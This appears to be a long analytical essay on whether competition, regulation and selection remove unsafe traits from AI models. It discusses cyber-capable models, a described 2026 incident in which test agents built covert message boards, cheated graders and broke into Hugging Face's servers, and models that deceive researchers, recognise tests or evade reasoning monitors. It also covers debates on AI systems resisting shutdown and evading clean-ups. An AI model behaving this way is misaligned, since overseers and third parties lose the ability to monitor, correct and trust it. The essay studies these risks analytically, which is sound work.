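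Companies fix some faults quickly under pressure from customers. In February 2024, Google stopped its Gemini chatbot from making pictures of people about three weeks after introducing the feature, because users who asked for German soldiers from the Second World War had received pictures of a racially diverse group. In July 2025, Replit's programming agent deleted a customer's live database during a test. Within days, Replit announced that it would keep the agent's experiments separate from live data. In both cases the user could see the fault, and a programmer who loses a database has a strong reason to switch products.

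Businesses have more reason than private users to care about some errors. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after a chatbot on the airline's website misinformed him about a discount for bereaved travellers. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. The sum was only about 800 Canadian dollars, but the decision means that a company may have to pay for its chatbot's errors. Businesses will therefore want accurate chatbots, and they are likely to test several before buying one, which private users rarely do.

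Rinehart (2026) argues in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment* that the pressure to release new models has created "powerful incentives to build better alignment tools", which help developers get AI systems to do what people want. Many others fear that competition will lead developers to neglect safety testing.

The history of chatbots includes a good example of users rewarding a real improvement in behaviour. In 2022, OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a small model trained on human ratings to those of GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger but had no such training. Models trained this way also followed instructions better and gave truthful answers more often. Customers have little use for a model that ignores requests, so developers had a commercial reason to work on this problem, and ChatGPT's success later that year gave them a stronger one.

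But training on human approval, the technique that made those models popular, also made a model too agreeable in April 2025. People who rate replies notice when a model ignores their question and mark it down, but they are much less likely to mark it down for agreeing with them. So competition improves alignment in the sense of doing what the user asks and likes, and Grok was well aligned in this sense even when it complied with a request to undress a stranger in an image.

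A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *AI values will be shaped by a variety of forces*, argues more broadly that companies have to satisfy both customers and the law, and that these constraints already affected how GPT-4 came to market and will probably continue to apply to more advanced systems. This is a weak version of the filter argument, since it relies on regulation as well as competition. The post also acknowledges that training and running large models is so expensive that only a few companies may be able to do it, which would make competition less likely to replace a bad one. If those few companies share a fault, unhappy customers cannot switch to a company without it.

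The most direct evidence would be figures showing whether developers lose customers after a safety failure, but very few are public. We can't detect such losses from total sales while the whole market is growing. Suppose a company has 100 million users, loses 3 per cent of them because of an incident, and then grows by 5 per cent the next month. It now has about 102 million users, and its managers may conclude that users didn't mind the incident. To detect the loss, we would need to compare the company with similar rivals that had no incident. We would also need to know why people left, because complaints about price, quality or politics can cause the same fall as complaints about safety.

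### The same fault under different buyers

Sycophancy can be an advantage or a handicap for a model, depending on the buyer. A company that uses a model to review its programmers' work wants it to find mistakes. If the model praises a faulty program, the company sees the program fail and bears the loss, so competition for this work should favour blunt models. Someone who asks a chatbot about a quarrel with her husband has no similar test of its advice. If the marriage ends two years later, she is unlikely to blame the chatbot and may well go back to it for sympathy.

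This suggests that users are good at removing faults that spoil the task at hand, such as a reply that ignores the question or an agent that deletes their files. They tend to reward systems whose harms feel like good service at the time. They also reward systems that help them harm other people, for example by misleading customers or misusing a colleague's photograph. More experience with AI won't necessarily change this, because a swindler who gets better at choosing models will choose the ones that deceive people best.

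A developer can try to protect less demanding users by training one model for everybody, since pressure from companies that want honest code reviews may also make the model franker about personal quarrels. But developers can also give a model a different manner for each kind of customer, so people who want flattery could still get it even if programmers get honest criticism. OpenAI responded to the April episode partly by promising users a choice of personalities.

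## Dangerous abilities that come with useful ones, and who holds them back

A company that uses an AI model to review its programs wants it to find security flaws before a criminal does. The filter argument's separability premise holds here only if developers can build a model that repairs flaws but can't exploit them. They haven't managed this with their best models, so they have tried to control who can use the dangerous part of the skill.

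### One flaw, two uses

FFmpeg is a free program that many websites use to process video. In one common video format, it divides each frame into slices and keeps a table of which slice each part of the picture belongs to. The number 65,535 in this table means "no slice yet". Ordinary videos have only a few slices per frame, but somebody could make a frame with 65,536, numbered from 0 to 65,535. When FFmpeg reaches the last one, it treats an empty place in the table as part of that slice, writes data to the wrong part of the computer's memory, and crashes.

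Understanding this flaw lets a programmer repair FFmpeg by limiting the number of slices, but it also lets an attacker make a video that crashes the program. Claude Mythos Preview, a model the AI company Anthropic announced in April 2026, found the flaw after it had gone unnoticed for 16 years. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), automated tests had run the faulty line five million times without detecting the problem.

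*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic's researchers looked for such flaws. They gave the model a program's source code on a computer with no internet connection and asked it to find a vulnerability. The model read the code, ran the program to check possible flaws, and wrote a report that included a way to trigger the flaw it found. Triggering the flaw shows that it is real, so a good report contains the beginning of an attack.

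But crashing a program is easier than taking control of it, and Carlini and colleagues think it would be hard to use the FFmpeg flaw to do much more than crash the program. For a short time, the useful skill came largely without the dangerous one. An earlier Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6, was good at finding and repairing flaws but very poor at turning them into working exploits, programs that use a flaw to break in. When the researchers had it try this with flaws in the Firefox browser, it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts.

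When the researchers repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it produced 181 working exploits. Carlini and colleagues say that Anthropic did not explicitly train the model to do this. The ability came from general improvements in programming, reasoning and working without supervision, which also made the model better at repairing flaws. The gap between the two skills in Opus 4.6 was probably temporary. Keeping that gap might have required Anthropic to give up some of the general improvement that customers pay for.

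Even a model that only repaired flaws would help attackers, who can compare the old and new versions of a program to see what was wrong. This used to take experts weeks. The Decoder's *Anthropic study shows AI needs hours not weeks to build exploits* reports that AI has cut this to hours, although an attacker still has to find computers without the repair, deliver the exploit and avoid detection.

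Buyers who reward the useful skill therefore also select the dangerous one. Suppose three rival models have equal market shares and score 1, 2 and 3 at repairing flaws, with the same scores for exploiting them. If buyers adopt the models in proportion to their repair scores, the shares become one-sixth, one-third and one-half. The average exploiting score rises from 2 to 2.33, even if no buyer wanted a model that could break into computers.

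### How fast the skill is growing

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gives models security tasks and estimates how long each would take a human expert. It then works out the length of task that a model can complete 80 per cent of the time, which was 16 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, the institute estimated in November 2025 that this length was doubling every eight months, but by February 2026 it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months. The revision raises the implied growth over a year from a factor of 2.8 to a factor of 5.9.

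Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than either trend predicted. AISI can't say by how much, because Mythos Preview completed all six of AISI's longest tasks on every attempt. It also doesn't know whether the two models are exceptions or the start of a faster trend. A later version of Mythos Preview completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network in six of ten attempts. The network was small and had no active defences, and the attacker started inside it, so these results don't show how well the model would do against a bank.

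AISI compares its figures with those of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models on general software engineering. METR's results imply that the length of task models can complete has doubled about every 4.2 months since late 2024, close to AISI's February estimate for security tasks. We would expect this if security skill comes with general programming skill, but two separate abilities could also grow at similar rates because developers train models with more computing power each year.

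### Suppressing an ability without removing it

The link between repairing and exploiting flaws looks more like pleiotropy than hitchhiking, since the same improvements produce both skills. But the comparison with genes has an important limit, because a developer can let a model exploit flaws for one customer and have it refuse another, while a person with the sickle-cell variant carries it even where there is no malaria.

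On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model at the time, was the first it had placed at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, its rules for dangerous abilities. A model reaches this level if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected systems and write working exploits for them without human help. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target given only a general goal. In tests led by experts, Astra built an attack that ran commands on a computer as soon as its browser opened a particular file.

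OpenAI released Astra that month anyway, with several layers of protection. It trained the model to refuse harmful requests, added programs that look for misuse, and initially limited advanced security work to a small group of testers. In tests with jailbreaks (prompts designed to trick a model into helping), Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of success, an attacker would have a 59 per cent chance of getting past the refusals at least once in ten attempts. Real attempts aren't independent, but the calculation shows why OpenAI needs the other layers, which may stop an attacker who gets past this one.

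These protections leave the ability in the model. OpenAI's published results for Astra on exploit-writing tests come from the version that approved defenders can use, not the ordinary one. Anthropic likewise restricted Mythos Preview to 11 partner organizations and more than 40 others that build or maintain important software. On 6 October 2026, Anthropic introduced three tiers of access that let approved security professionals use its most capable models with less blocking.

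A gene that a species no longer needs tends to decay, because selection stops removing the mutations that damage it. Cave fish probably lost their eyesight partly this way. A suppressed ability in an AI model doesn't decay, because every copy is exact and developers keep improving the programming skill it depends on. If someone stole or published the model's weights, other people could try to remove its refusals, and the developer's limits on access would no longer apply.

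Safeguards also make a product less pleasant to use. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI warned Astra's safeguards might slow, pause or stop legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to security. A programmer whose overnight job stops needlessly may prefer a rival product with weaker safeguards. Customers may then select against the safeguards while still selecting for the ability those safeguards are supposed to control. OpenAI said it planned to reduce these interruptions over time, which could mean making the safeguards more accurate or only loosening them.

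### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI calls Internal Model 1. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, which required them to exploit software flaws to retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI had weakened the usual safeguards to measure what the models could do.

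The test computers were not supposed to have internet access, but they could reach a service for installing software packages. During training in May, agents began to leave files there that other agents could read, and the service became an unauthorized message board. They also got it to send requests to the internet for them. One of OpenAI's teams noticed some of this in late May. The managers who dealt with a breakdown of the service in early July didn't realize what it meant.

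OpenAI's engineers rebuilt the service, accidentally erasing the message board, and restarted the tests. By 8 July, the agents had made a new board by writing messages in the names of directories. The rebuild had not removed their tendency to build one. Over the next few days, agents searched elsewhere for the answers to their test, found login details that people had accidentally made public, and used them with several previously unknown flaws to take control of many of Hugging Face's servers. Some agents declined to take part. One agent wrote in its reasoning that the attack was "arguably unauthorized", but then mentioned its goal of finding the solution.

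Selection during training had probably made this more likely. OpenAI found that agents increasingly cheated in one of the training runs behind Internal Model 1, for example by searching for hidden files or the code that graded them. The training then reinforced this behaviour, because a grader that checks only whether the answer is correct rewards cheating and honest work equally. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, an article on the company's report, OpenAI concluded that the intrusion was as much a failure of alignment as of security.

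Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. Three days later, an alert at OpenAI led to the discovery that its own agents were responsible, and OpenAI then quarantined the model's weights. Customers could not have removed Internal Model 1 by refusing to buy it, because OpenAI never intended to sell it. They also had little reason to complain, since the attack didn't affect their data or the products they used. The harm was an externality because it fell on another company.

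So the developer removed the model, but not in time to protect the victim. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. Even inside one company, the visibility premise held only in part, because the people who saw the fault couldn't stop the tests. OpenAI says its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible, but OpenAI had improved the monitor using what it learned from that attack.

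### Pauses in training

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, announced that the company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. OpenAI cited the attack and Astra's growing skill at breaking into computers. It had said on 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could no longer rule out the Critical level for Astra. It restarted its largest postponed training run on 28 August, after setting new security requirements.

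The pause gave engineers time to separate risky work from the internet and to monitor more of the agents' reasoning, but it did not make any model less capable. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing power a task needs. If this applied to all its work, the company would get about 17 per cent less done than an unmonitored rival with the same computing power. Most customers can't see the difference in safety, but they may notice a higher price or a later release. OpenAI therefore acted against its short-term commercial interest, although another public attack might have been much more expensive.

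OpenAI paused training a second time in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October, after OpenAI had cut off internet access and set teams of AI agents to look for ways out. The agents found several previously unknown flaws in OpenAI's defences and one in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, whose maintainers then released a fix. The skill that made the pause necessary thus also helped repair OpenAI's defences and another group's software.

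On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety research organization, reported further weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had repaired all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. By then, OpenAI had informed more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents.

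OpenAI decided when to stop training and when to resume it in both cases. Its victims and outside reviewers supplied some of the pressure and information, and governments may also have influenced it, but there is little sign that any of them could have prevented training from resuming.

### The model that OpenAI shelved

At the end of September, Reuters relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October. The company had expected the model to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026). In internal tests, it did not always follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and took actions beyond its assigned tasks. *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon,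 2026) cites a *New York Times* report that the model hadn't met safety standards.

OpenAI scrapped this model's release before customers could buy it, but it may have had them in mind. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the model wasn't as good as it wanted at "staying within scope and authorization", or at telling users what work it had done. A business that gives a model access to its accounts cares about both. Some of OpenAI's caution may therefore have been ordinary quality control. That would support the weak version of the filter argument more than a decision made purely for the public's benefit would.

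On 17 November, about seven weeks later, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* advertises better professional work and coding at lower cost. According to the accompanying safety report, quoted in the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, this model and a smaller one released the same day are the most capable at cybersecurity that OpenAI has released, and GPT-6.2 Astra also meets the Critical threshold. The two models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but were more likely to leave known obstacles out of reports on their work.

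OpenAI discarded one variant, but its successor kept the dangerous ability. We should expect this when the ability comes with what customers want. The company can select for models that obey restrictions, and it may have done so here, but it has shown no sign of selecting for models that are worse at breaking into computers.

### When a model can tell that it is in a test

A breeder can discard only the faults she can see. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI made a test from the hardest ExploitGym tasks, with tempting but forbidden targets nearby. GPT-5.6 Sol without its normal safeguards went after these targets in 56 per cent of runs, while OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra never did. This is encouraging, particularly as Astra still solved some of the tasks honestly. But the test closely resembles an attack OpenAI already knew about, and a model may behave better if it recognises a test.

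Suppose a model misbehaves in 1 per cent of situations that it treats as real, but recognizes nine tests out of ten and always behaves well in those. Its developer will see misbehaviour in only 0.1 per cent of tests. Another model misbehaves in 0.5 per cent of situations and never recognizes a test, so its developer will see misbehaviour in 0.5 per cent of tests. A developer who relies on these results to choose between the two will release the more dangerous model. Over many generations, this kind of selection would favour models that recognize tests well.

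Developers have some evidence of this problem. According to passages Mowshowitz quotes, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of knowing when OpenAI was evaluating it. He argues that if tests are becoming less reliable, similar scores mean that developers are losing ground. The scores don't show how much, because nobody knows how the model would have behaved if it had mistaken every test for real work.

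Developers also read the reasoning that models write down before they act. In July, agents wrote plainly in their reasoning that they were attacking another company. Monitors could have caught this, but OpenAI wasn't running any on those tests. GPT-6.2 Astra was better than its predecessor at evading this kind of monitoring in some tests. If the trend continues, developers will have to depend more on observing what models do, which a well-timed deception would hide.

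### Rivals who may not wait

Holding a model back protects people only until somebody else releases a similar one. When Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview in April, OpenAI was already finishing a comparable model for its own small group of companies, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026). Carlini and colleagues say Anthropic's aim in restricting the model was to let defenders start securing the most important systems before similar models became widely available. More than 99 per cent of the flaws they had found were still unrepaired at the time, so even a few months' delay was valuable.

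Carlini and colleagues expect powerful models to help defenders more than attackers in the end, though they warn that the transition may be tumultuous. They compare the models to fuzzers, programs that look for flaws by feeding software huge numbers of random inputs. Fuzzers did help attackers, as people had feared, but they are now an important part of defence. The comparison is reasonable for software whose owners can update it quickly, but less reassuring for hospital equipment and factory controls, which are hard to update.

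Restrictions on a model are useful for longer when other models are further behind. The security company AISLE isolated the code containing flaws that Anthropic had publicized and gave it to small models that anyone can download. AISLE's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* reports that all eight models tested detected the best-known flaw. But AISLE had already chosen the right code for them, which is a large part of the work. *Are Mythos' Cyber Capabilities Overstated?*, an essay by a security tester, argues that the result doesn't hold up when the models work under similar conditions, and that Mythos is well ahead on tests of these skills. AISLE's experiment is better evidence that small models can check a suspected flaw than that they can replace Mythos.

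Anthropic had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It changed this part of its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, and according to the news site Semafor, it would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. A sensible argument for the change is that if a careful company stops while a careless one continues, the careless one may develop the same dangerous ability anyway.

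But the rule provides least protection when competition is closest. If three companies are within a month of one another, none has a significant lead, so none would pause under this rule. Each could correctly say that stopping alone would achieve little. OpenAI's pauses show that a company in a close race will sometimes still stop for a few weeks after a public failure, but not that it would stop for a year or that investors would let it. Bloomberg notes that GPT-6.2 Astra came out days before Anthropic's shares were due to start trading, and that OpenAI advertised the model's advantage over Anthropic's best Fable model on a test of professional work.

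### What the law adds

A law can require the same precaution of every company, so that a careful developer doesn't lose customers to a careless one. It can also give outsiders information that customers and victims lack. Illinois has enacted an audit requirement for AI developers. Auditors can examine internal records and compare what a company did with what it promised, which would help make the visibility premise true.

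The investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows why it matters who sets the terms of an audit. OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research to study the attack, and they produced a 91-page analysis. But Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. The agents had begun using the message board in May and were still breaking into OpenAI's own systems on 19 July. A legal requirement can give auditors a wider scope and doesn't depend on an invitation. But an audit removes a dangerous model only if somebody has the power to act on its findings.

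The European Union has given such a power to its executive, the European Commission. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. It can also restrict a model's sale in the EU, or order the developer to withdraw or recall it. Such an order directly reduces the model's fitness, because the developer can no longer sell it to the EU's 450 million people.

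Controlling the market is less useful against a model that nobody is selling. Internal Model 1 did its damage during testing, so a ban on its sale would have made no difference. A recall order also cannot retrieve weights that people have already downloaded.

At the national level, the United States has so far relied on a promise from companies. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord on "super intelligence", which the Associated Press described as an agreement for companies to police themselves. It calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. A company that broke its promise would risk embarrassment and perhaps stricter laws, but could keep selling the model.

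## Whether AI is bred or evolves in the wild

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra much as a breeder decides not to breed from a dog that bites. As long as people make such decisions, the safety of future AI systems depends largely on how well they choose. Some researchers think that people are losing this control and that AI systems may come to evolve as wild animals do. Selection would then favour the dangerous systems that are hardest to get rid of.

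### Hendrycks's argument

Dan Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that AI development meets Lewontin's three conditions, that competition will weaken people's control over which systems spread, and that natural selection tends to favour selfish behaviour. He concludes that the most influential AI systems will probably be selfish, meaning that they will spread their own information at the expense of others, whether or not they intend to. For example, male lions often kill cubs fathered by other males. This makes the mothers ready to mate sooner, so the lion leaves more offspring, and he doesn't need to know this for it to happen.

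The premise that AI meets Lewontin's conditions for natural selection is the easiest to accept, because AI models vary, resemble their predecessors and spread at different rates. But meeting these conditions is not enough reason to expect AI to become selfish, since hammers meet them too.

To support the premise about competition, Hendrycks imagines a company that uses an AI system to write its advertisements. The company checks the results carefully at first, stops checking after a long period without mistakes, and eventually gives the system a bank account and a vague instruction to run the next campaign. Rivals have to do the same or fall behind. Some of them replace the rule "don't break the law" with "don't get caught breaking the law", which gives their systems more ways to make money.

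Hendrycks draws his evidence from the history of AI. Engineers could inspect the rules of Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997. Programs that learn for themselves later replaced that kind of system because they performed better, although people understood them less well. Hendrycks accepts that companies have some commercial reasons to make models safer, but thinks the desire for performance outweighs them. This history shows that people will give up transparency for performance, but not that they have given up control over which systems to copy, since researchers adopted the new methods deliberately.

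The premise about selfishness doesn't require an AI system to want anything. Hendrycks compares a system that is easy to switch off with one so entangled in its owner's daily work that removing it would be a nuisance. Suppose companies switch off 20 per cent of the easy systems each year but only 5 per cent of the entangled ones, and replace them with copies of the systems still in use. The ratio of entangled to easy systems then grows by a factor of about 1.19 (0.95/0.8) each year. If the two kinds start out equally common, entangled systems make up about 85 per cent of the total after ten years.

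Evolution has also produced a lot of cooperation, but Hendrycks doubts that it will lead AI to cooperate with us. Animals help relatives who share their genes and partners who return favours. AI systems aren't our relatives, and once they are much more capable than people, they may gain little from trading with us. He doesn't expect greater intelligence to make them kind, either. That would require that moral truths exist, that reason can discover them, that they are good for humans, and that AI systems act on them. These are good reasons not to rely on evolution to make AI benevolent, but they leave open what happens if people select against selfishness.

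### Breeding against aggression

Boudry and Friederich think Hendrycks uses "natural selection" in two senses. He uses Lewontin's broad definition to show that AI systems undergo selection, but his evidence that selection produces selfishness comes mostly from wild animals, which nobody breeds. He therefore moves from selection in general to blind selection. Hendrycks ignores the difference between natural and artificial selection because it has little theoretical importance in biology. Boudry and Friederich agree that both satisfy Lewontin's conditions, but say the difference is crucial for predicting which traits will spread.

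Their main example is dogs. Breeders have selected many breeds for obedience and low aggression, and people often kill a dog that attacks someone, or at least prevent it from breeding. Aggression therefore lowers a dog's fitness. Selection can quickly make other animals tamer too. In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began an experiment in which he and his colleagues bred only the tamest foxes from fur farms. About 18 per cent of the pups were eager for human contact by the tenth generation, and about 35 per cent by the twentieth. The breeders did not know which genes were responsible.

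Breeders also get results they did not intend. Darwin placed "unconscious selection" between deliberate breeding and natural selection. In unconscious selection, people keep the animals they like best without planning to change the breed. For example, many people liked flat-faced pugs, and as a result many pugs now struggle to breathe.

The market for AI probably resembles this more than it resembles Belyaev's experiment. In the entangled systems example, people make every decision to keep a system or switch it off, but nobody decides that systems in general should become harder to remove. Boudry and Friederich accept that competition can have unintended results, but they see no reason to expect a drive for dominance among them. They are right that being hard to remove is not a drive for dominance, but a company that found a serious fault in an entangled system would still have trouble getting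 rid of it.

Boudry and Friederich consider current AI domesticated, because GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by making slightly different copies of itself and competing with other models. But domestication comes in degrees. Most house cats choose their own mates, so biologists often regard cats as only partly domesticated. People could likewise lose control of AI gradually, for example by letting AI systems make more of the decisions about which versions to keep.

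### Selecting what one cannot see clearly

Boudry and Friederich concede that AI differs from aircraft and nuclear reactors in two ways that make it harder to control, but they argue that neither makes selection blind. The first is its range of uses, since a general AI system could help someone make a biological weapon, concentrate political power, or do harm in ways nobody has thought of. They reply that a wide range of uses also brings many kinds of tests. The second is opacity, which they answer with their comparison to farmers who bred crops without knowing about DNA.

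*Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) presents an economic model in which buyers can't see directly how well a machine serves its purpose, so they judge it by noisy signals of its performance. Market prices reflect these signals and can encourage firms to use well-aligned machines, but the machines' opacity limits this effect.

How much harm the noise does depends on its source. Suppose a machine's score is its true quality plus an error that varies as much as quality does. If buyers keep the better-scoring half, average quality rises by about 0.56 standard deviations, compared with 0.80 if the scores were perfect. When the errors are luck, selection still improves quality, but more slowly. If the error is instead a lasting trait that new models inherit, such as an ability to look good in tests, selection also increases that trait by 0.56 standard deviations, so buyers breed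 machines that are better at misleading them.

A more serious version of this problem is that an AI system might understand how people select models and hide its selfish aims until after its release. Hendrycks compares this to Volkswagen's diesel cars, whose software reduced their emissions only during official tests. Boudry and Friederich answer that a system would hide selfish aims only if it already had them, so the argument assumes the selfishness it is supposed to explain. For natural selection to produce that selfishness, systems would have to become gradually more selfish over many generations without developers noticing and selecting against the trait. Boudry and Friederich know of no compelling reason to expect this.

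This is a good reply to the claim that selection will create selfish aims from nothing. It is less reassuring about safety, because deception could begin in some other way and then survive selection. Engineers wrote Volkswagen's software, and the company sold about 11 million cars with it because official tests failed to catch it. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that their argument doesn't rule out catastrophes from deception that begins without natural selection.

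### What feral AI would need

Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks on one point, that if AI systems copied themselves without supervision and competed for computing time and money over many generations, selection would probably favour systems that resist being switched off. Boudry and Friederich call such systems "feral", after domestic animals that escape and breed without human control.

Selection needs variation as well as copying. DNA copying makes occasional mistakes, but computers can copy a file perfectly, and a million identical copies would have no differences to select between. Variation would have to come from another source, such as systems that rewrite their own instructions. A system intelligent enough to do this well might also plan its successors. Boudry and Friederich would not call such selection blind, because the system would be directing it with foresight. This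 distinction matters for the theory, but people would have lost control in either case.

A reader commenting on Boudry's later essay, *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, pointed out that feral dogs differ from wolves because they descend from animals that people selected. Feral dogs may be more aggressive than pets, but they still wag their tails and are more likely to lick people than bite them. Feral AI systems would likewise start out with habits that developers had given them, such as obeying a request to shut down.

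How long those habits lasted would depend on how much they reduced copying. As with a harmful mutation, a 10 per cent disadvantage would halve the ratio of obedient to disobedient systems about every seven rounds of copying. Seven rounds take many years in dogs but could take much less time in software. So the inherited habits might give people time to respond, but perhaps not much.

### Breeders and ecosystems

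In *Evolvable AI* (April 2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, two evolutionary biologists and an AI researcher, warned that AI could soon undergo Darwinian evolution. They distinguish two scenarios. In a breeder scenario, people set the standard for success and control reproduction. In an ecosystem scenario, selection arises in an open environment without anyone imposing it. The first corresponds closely to domestication and the second to blind selection among feral systems.

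Müller and his co-authors think an evolving system could be dangerous without being very intelligent. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a press release from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, gives their example of the rabies virus, which manipulates the mammals it infects without any intelligence. The press release adds that a system that copied itself efficiently would eventually take resources that people need.

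The best-known ecosystem of programs is Tierra, which the ecologist Thomas Ray built around 1990. In a simulated computer, he placed an 80-instruction program that could copy itself, and he introduced random errors. Copies competed for memory and processing time, and when memory filled up, Tierra deleted mostly the oldest programs. Nobody scored the programs for usefulness. Parasites of only 45 instructions soon appeared. They had lost the copying instructions and used their neighbours' instead, and they multiplied quickly because they were short. Some hosts evolved resistance, and other programs evolved to exploit the parasites.

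Tierra shows that selfish behaviour can evolve in software without intelligence or any human example to imitate. But Ray's programs did nothing except copy themselves, so anything that helped them copy was an advantage, whereas people keep an AI system because of the work it does. The programs also couldn't run outside the simulated computer, so Tierra is evidence of what selection can do in an ecosystem of programs, but not of how such an ecosystem might begin in the outside world.

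The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang and colleagues described in 2025, is closer to current AI development. It keeps an archive of agents that write code. Slashdot's *AI Improves At Improving Itself Using an Evolutionary Trick*, which quotes *IEEE Spectrum*, explains that in each round the machine picks an agent, has a language model make one change intended to improve the agent's coding, and tests the new version. Because the agents work on their own code, an improvement can also make them better at finding further improvements. The best agent's score on SWE-bench, a test of fixing software bugs, rose from 20 to 50 per cent.

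Müller and his co-authors see this as a step towards an ecosystem. Boudry replies that the machine is still a breeder scenario, because people chose SWE-bench and the other coding test that determine which agents have offspring. He is right, but the same project shows how a breeder's standard can go wrong. When the researchers tried to stop agents from falsely claiming to have used their tools, one agent improved its score by removing the markers the researchers used to detect false claims. They could discover this because they had kept a record of each agent's ancestors and changes.

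### Three ways to lose control of breeding

Publishing a model's weights lets many more people act as breeders. Müller and his co-authors, in a passage Boudry quotes, point out that a developer may select for docility, but a platform may later select for engagement and criminals for offensive ability. Rob Brooks writes in Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* that every new model adds to the variation on which selection can act.

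Boudry answers that selection by many separate breeders is still breeding. Thousands of medieval farmers improved their crops without a central plan, and dog owners with different tastes produced both greyhounds and poodles. He thinks this variety makes it less likely that all AI systems will develop the same drive for dominance. If a criminal breeds a system for fraud, the criminal's aims explain the harm.

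This may be right about dominance, but it doesn't support the argument that selection filters out dangerous designs. A kennel can stop breeding from an aggressive dog, but the line disappears only if every other kennel does the same. The more people who can copy a model, the more likely one of them will want a trait that everybody else rejects.

Müller and his co-authors also object to the comparison with farm animals. According to the press release, breeders have mostly selected for traits that don't affect human control. Breeding cows to give more milk, for example, doesn't make them better at escaping. But AI developers select for cognitive ability, which may help a system deceive people or escape, so each success may weaken the developers' control.

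Boudry replies that chess programs became far stronger than any human player without becoming harder to control. But a chess program only chooses moves, and people don't need to beat it at chess to switch it off. Agents that write code and use other computers are better evidence, and OpenAI's agents used those skills to get around restrictions in July 2026. However, GPT-6 Astra was both more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol and, in OpenAI's later test, much better at leaving forbidden targets alone. If that test is reliable, developers can sometimes increase ability and obedience together, as a farmer can select for both milk and a calm temperament.

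Finally, Müller and his co-authors argue that imperfect attempts to control evolving AI would favour systems that could evade them. In the same way, antibiotics kill most bacteria in a patient, but any resistant ones that survive can multiply.

Suppose a million copies of a program are loose on the internet, and 100 of them are better at hiding. A clean-up removes 99 per cent of the ordinary copies but only half of the evasive ones, leaving about 10,000 ordinary copies and 50 evasive ones. If the survivors multiply at the same rate until there are a million again, evasive copies make up about 0.5 per cent of them. After a second clean-up and recovery they make up 20 per cent, and after a third, 93 per cent. The first clean-up removes about 99 per cent of all copies, but a fourth would remove only 54 per cent.

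If defenders instead act before the survivors can multiply, about 125 copies would be left after the second clean-up and 14 after the third, and the last would probably be gone within a dozen clean-ups. Whether imperfect control breeds resistance faster than it reduces numbers therefore depends on how quickly the survivors recover, how much they vary, and how often defenders can repeat the clean-up.

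Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), an edited version of Boudry's essay, notes that smallpox is the only human infectious disease that people have eradicated. Smallpox had no animal hosts and caused an obvious rash, so health workers could find the remaining cases and vaccinate the people around them. A program that can hide on computers around the world would be much harder to eradicate.

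### The July exchange

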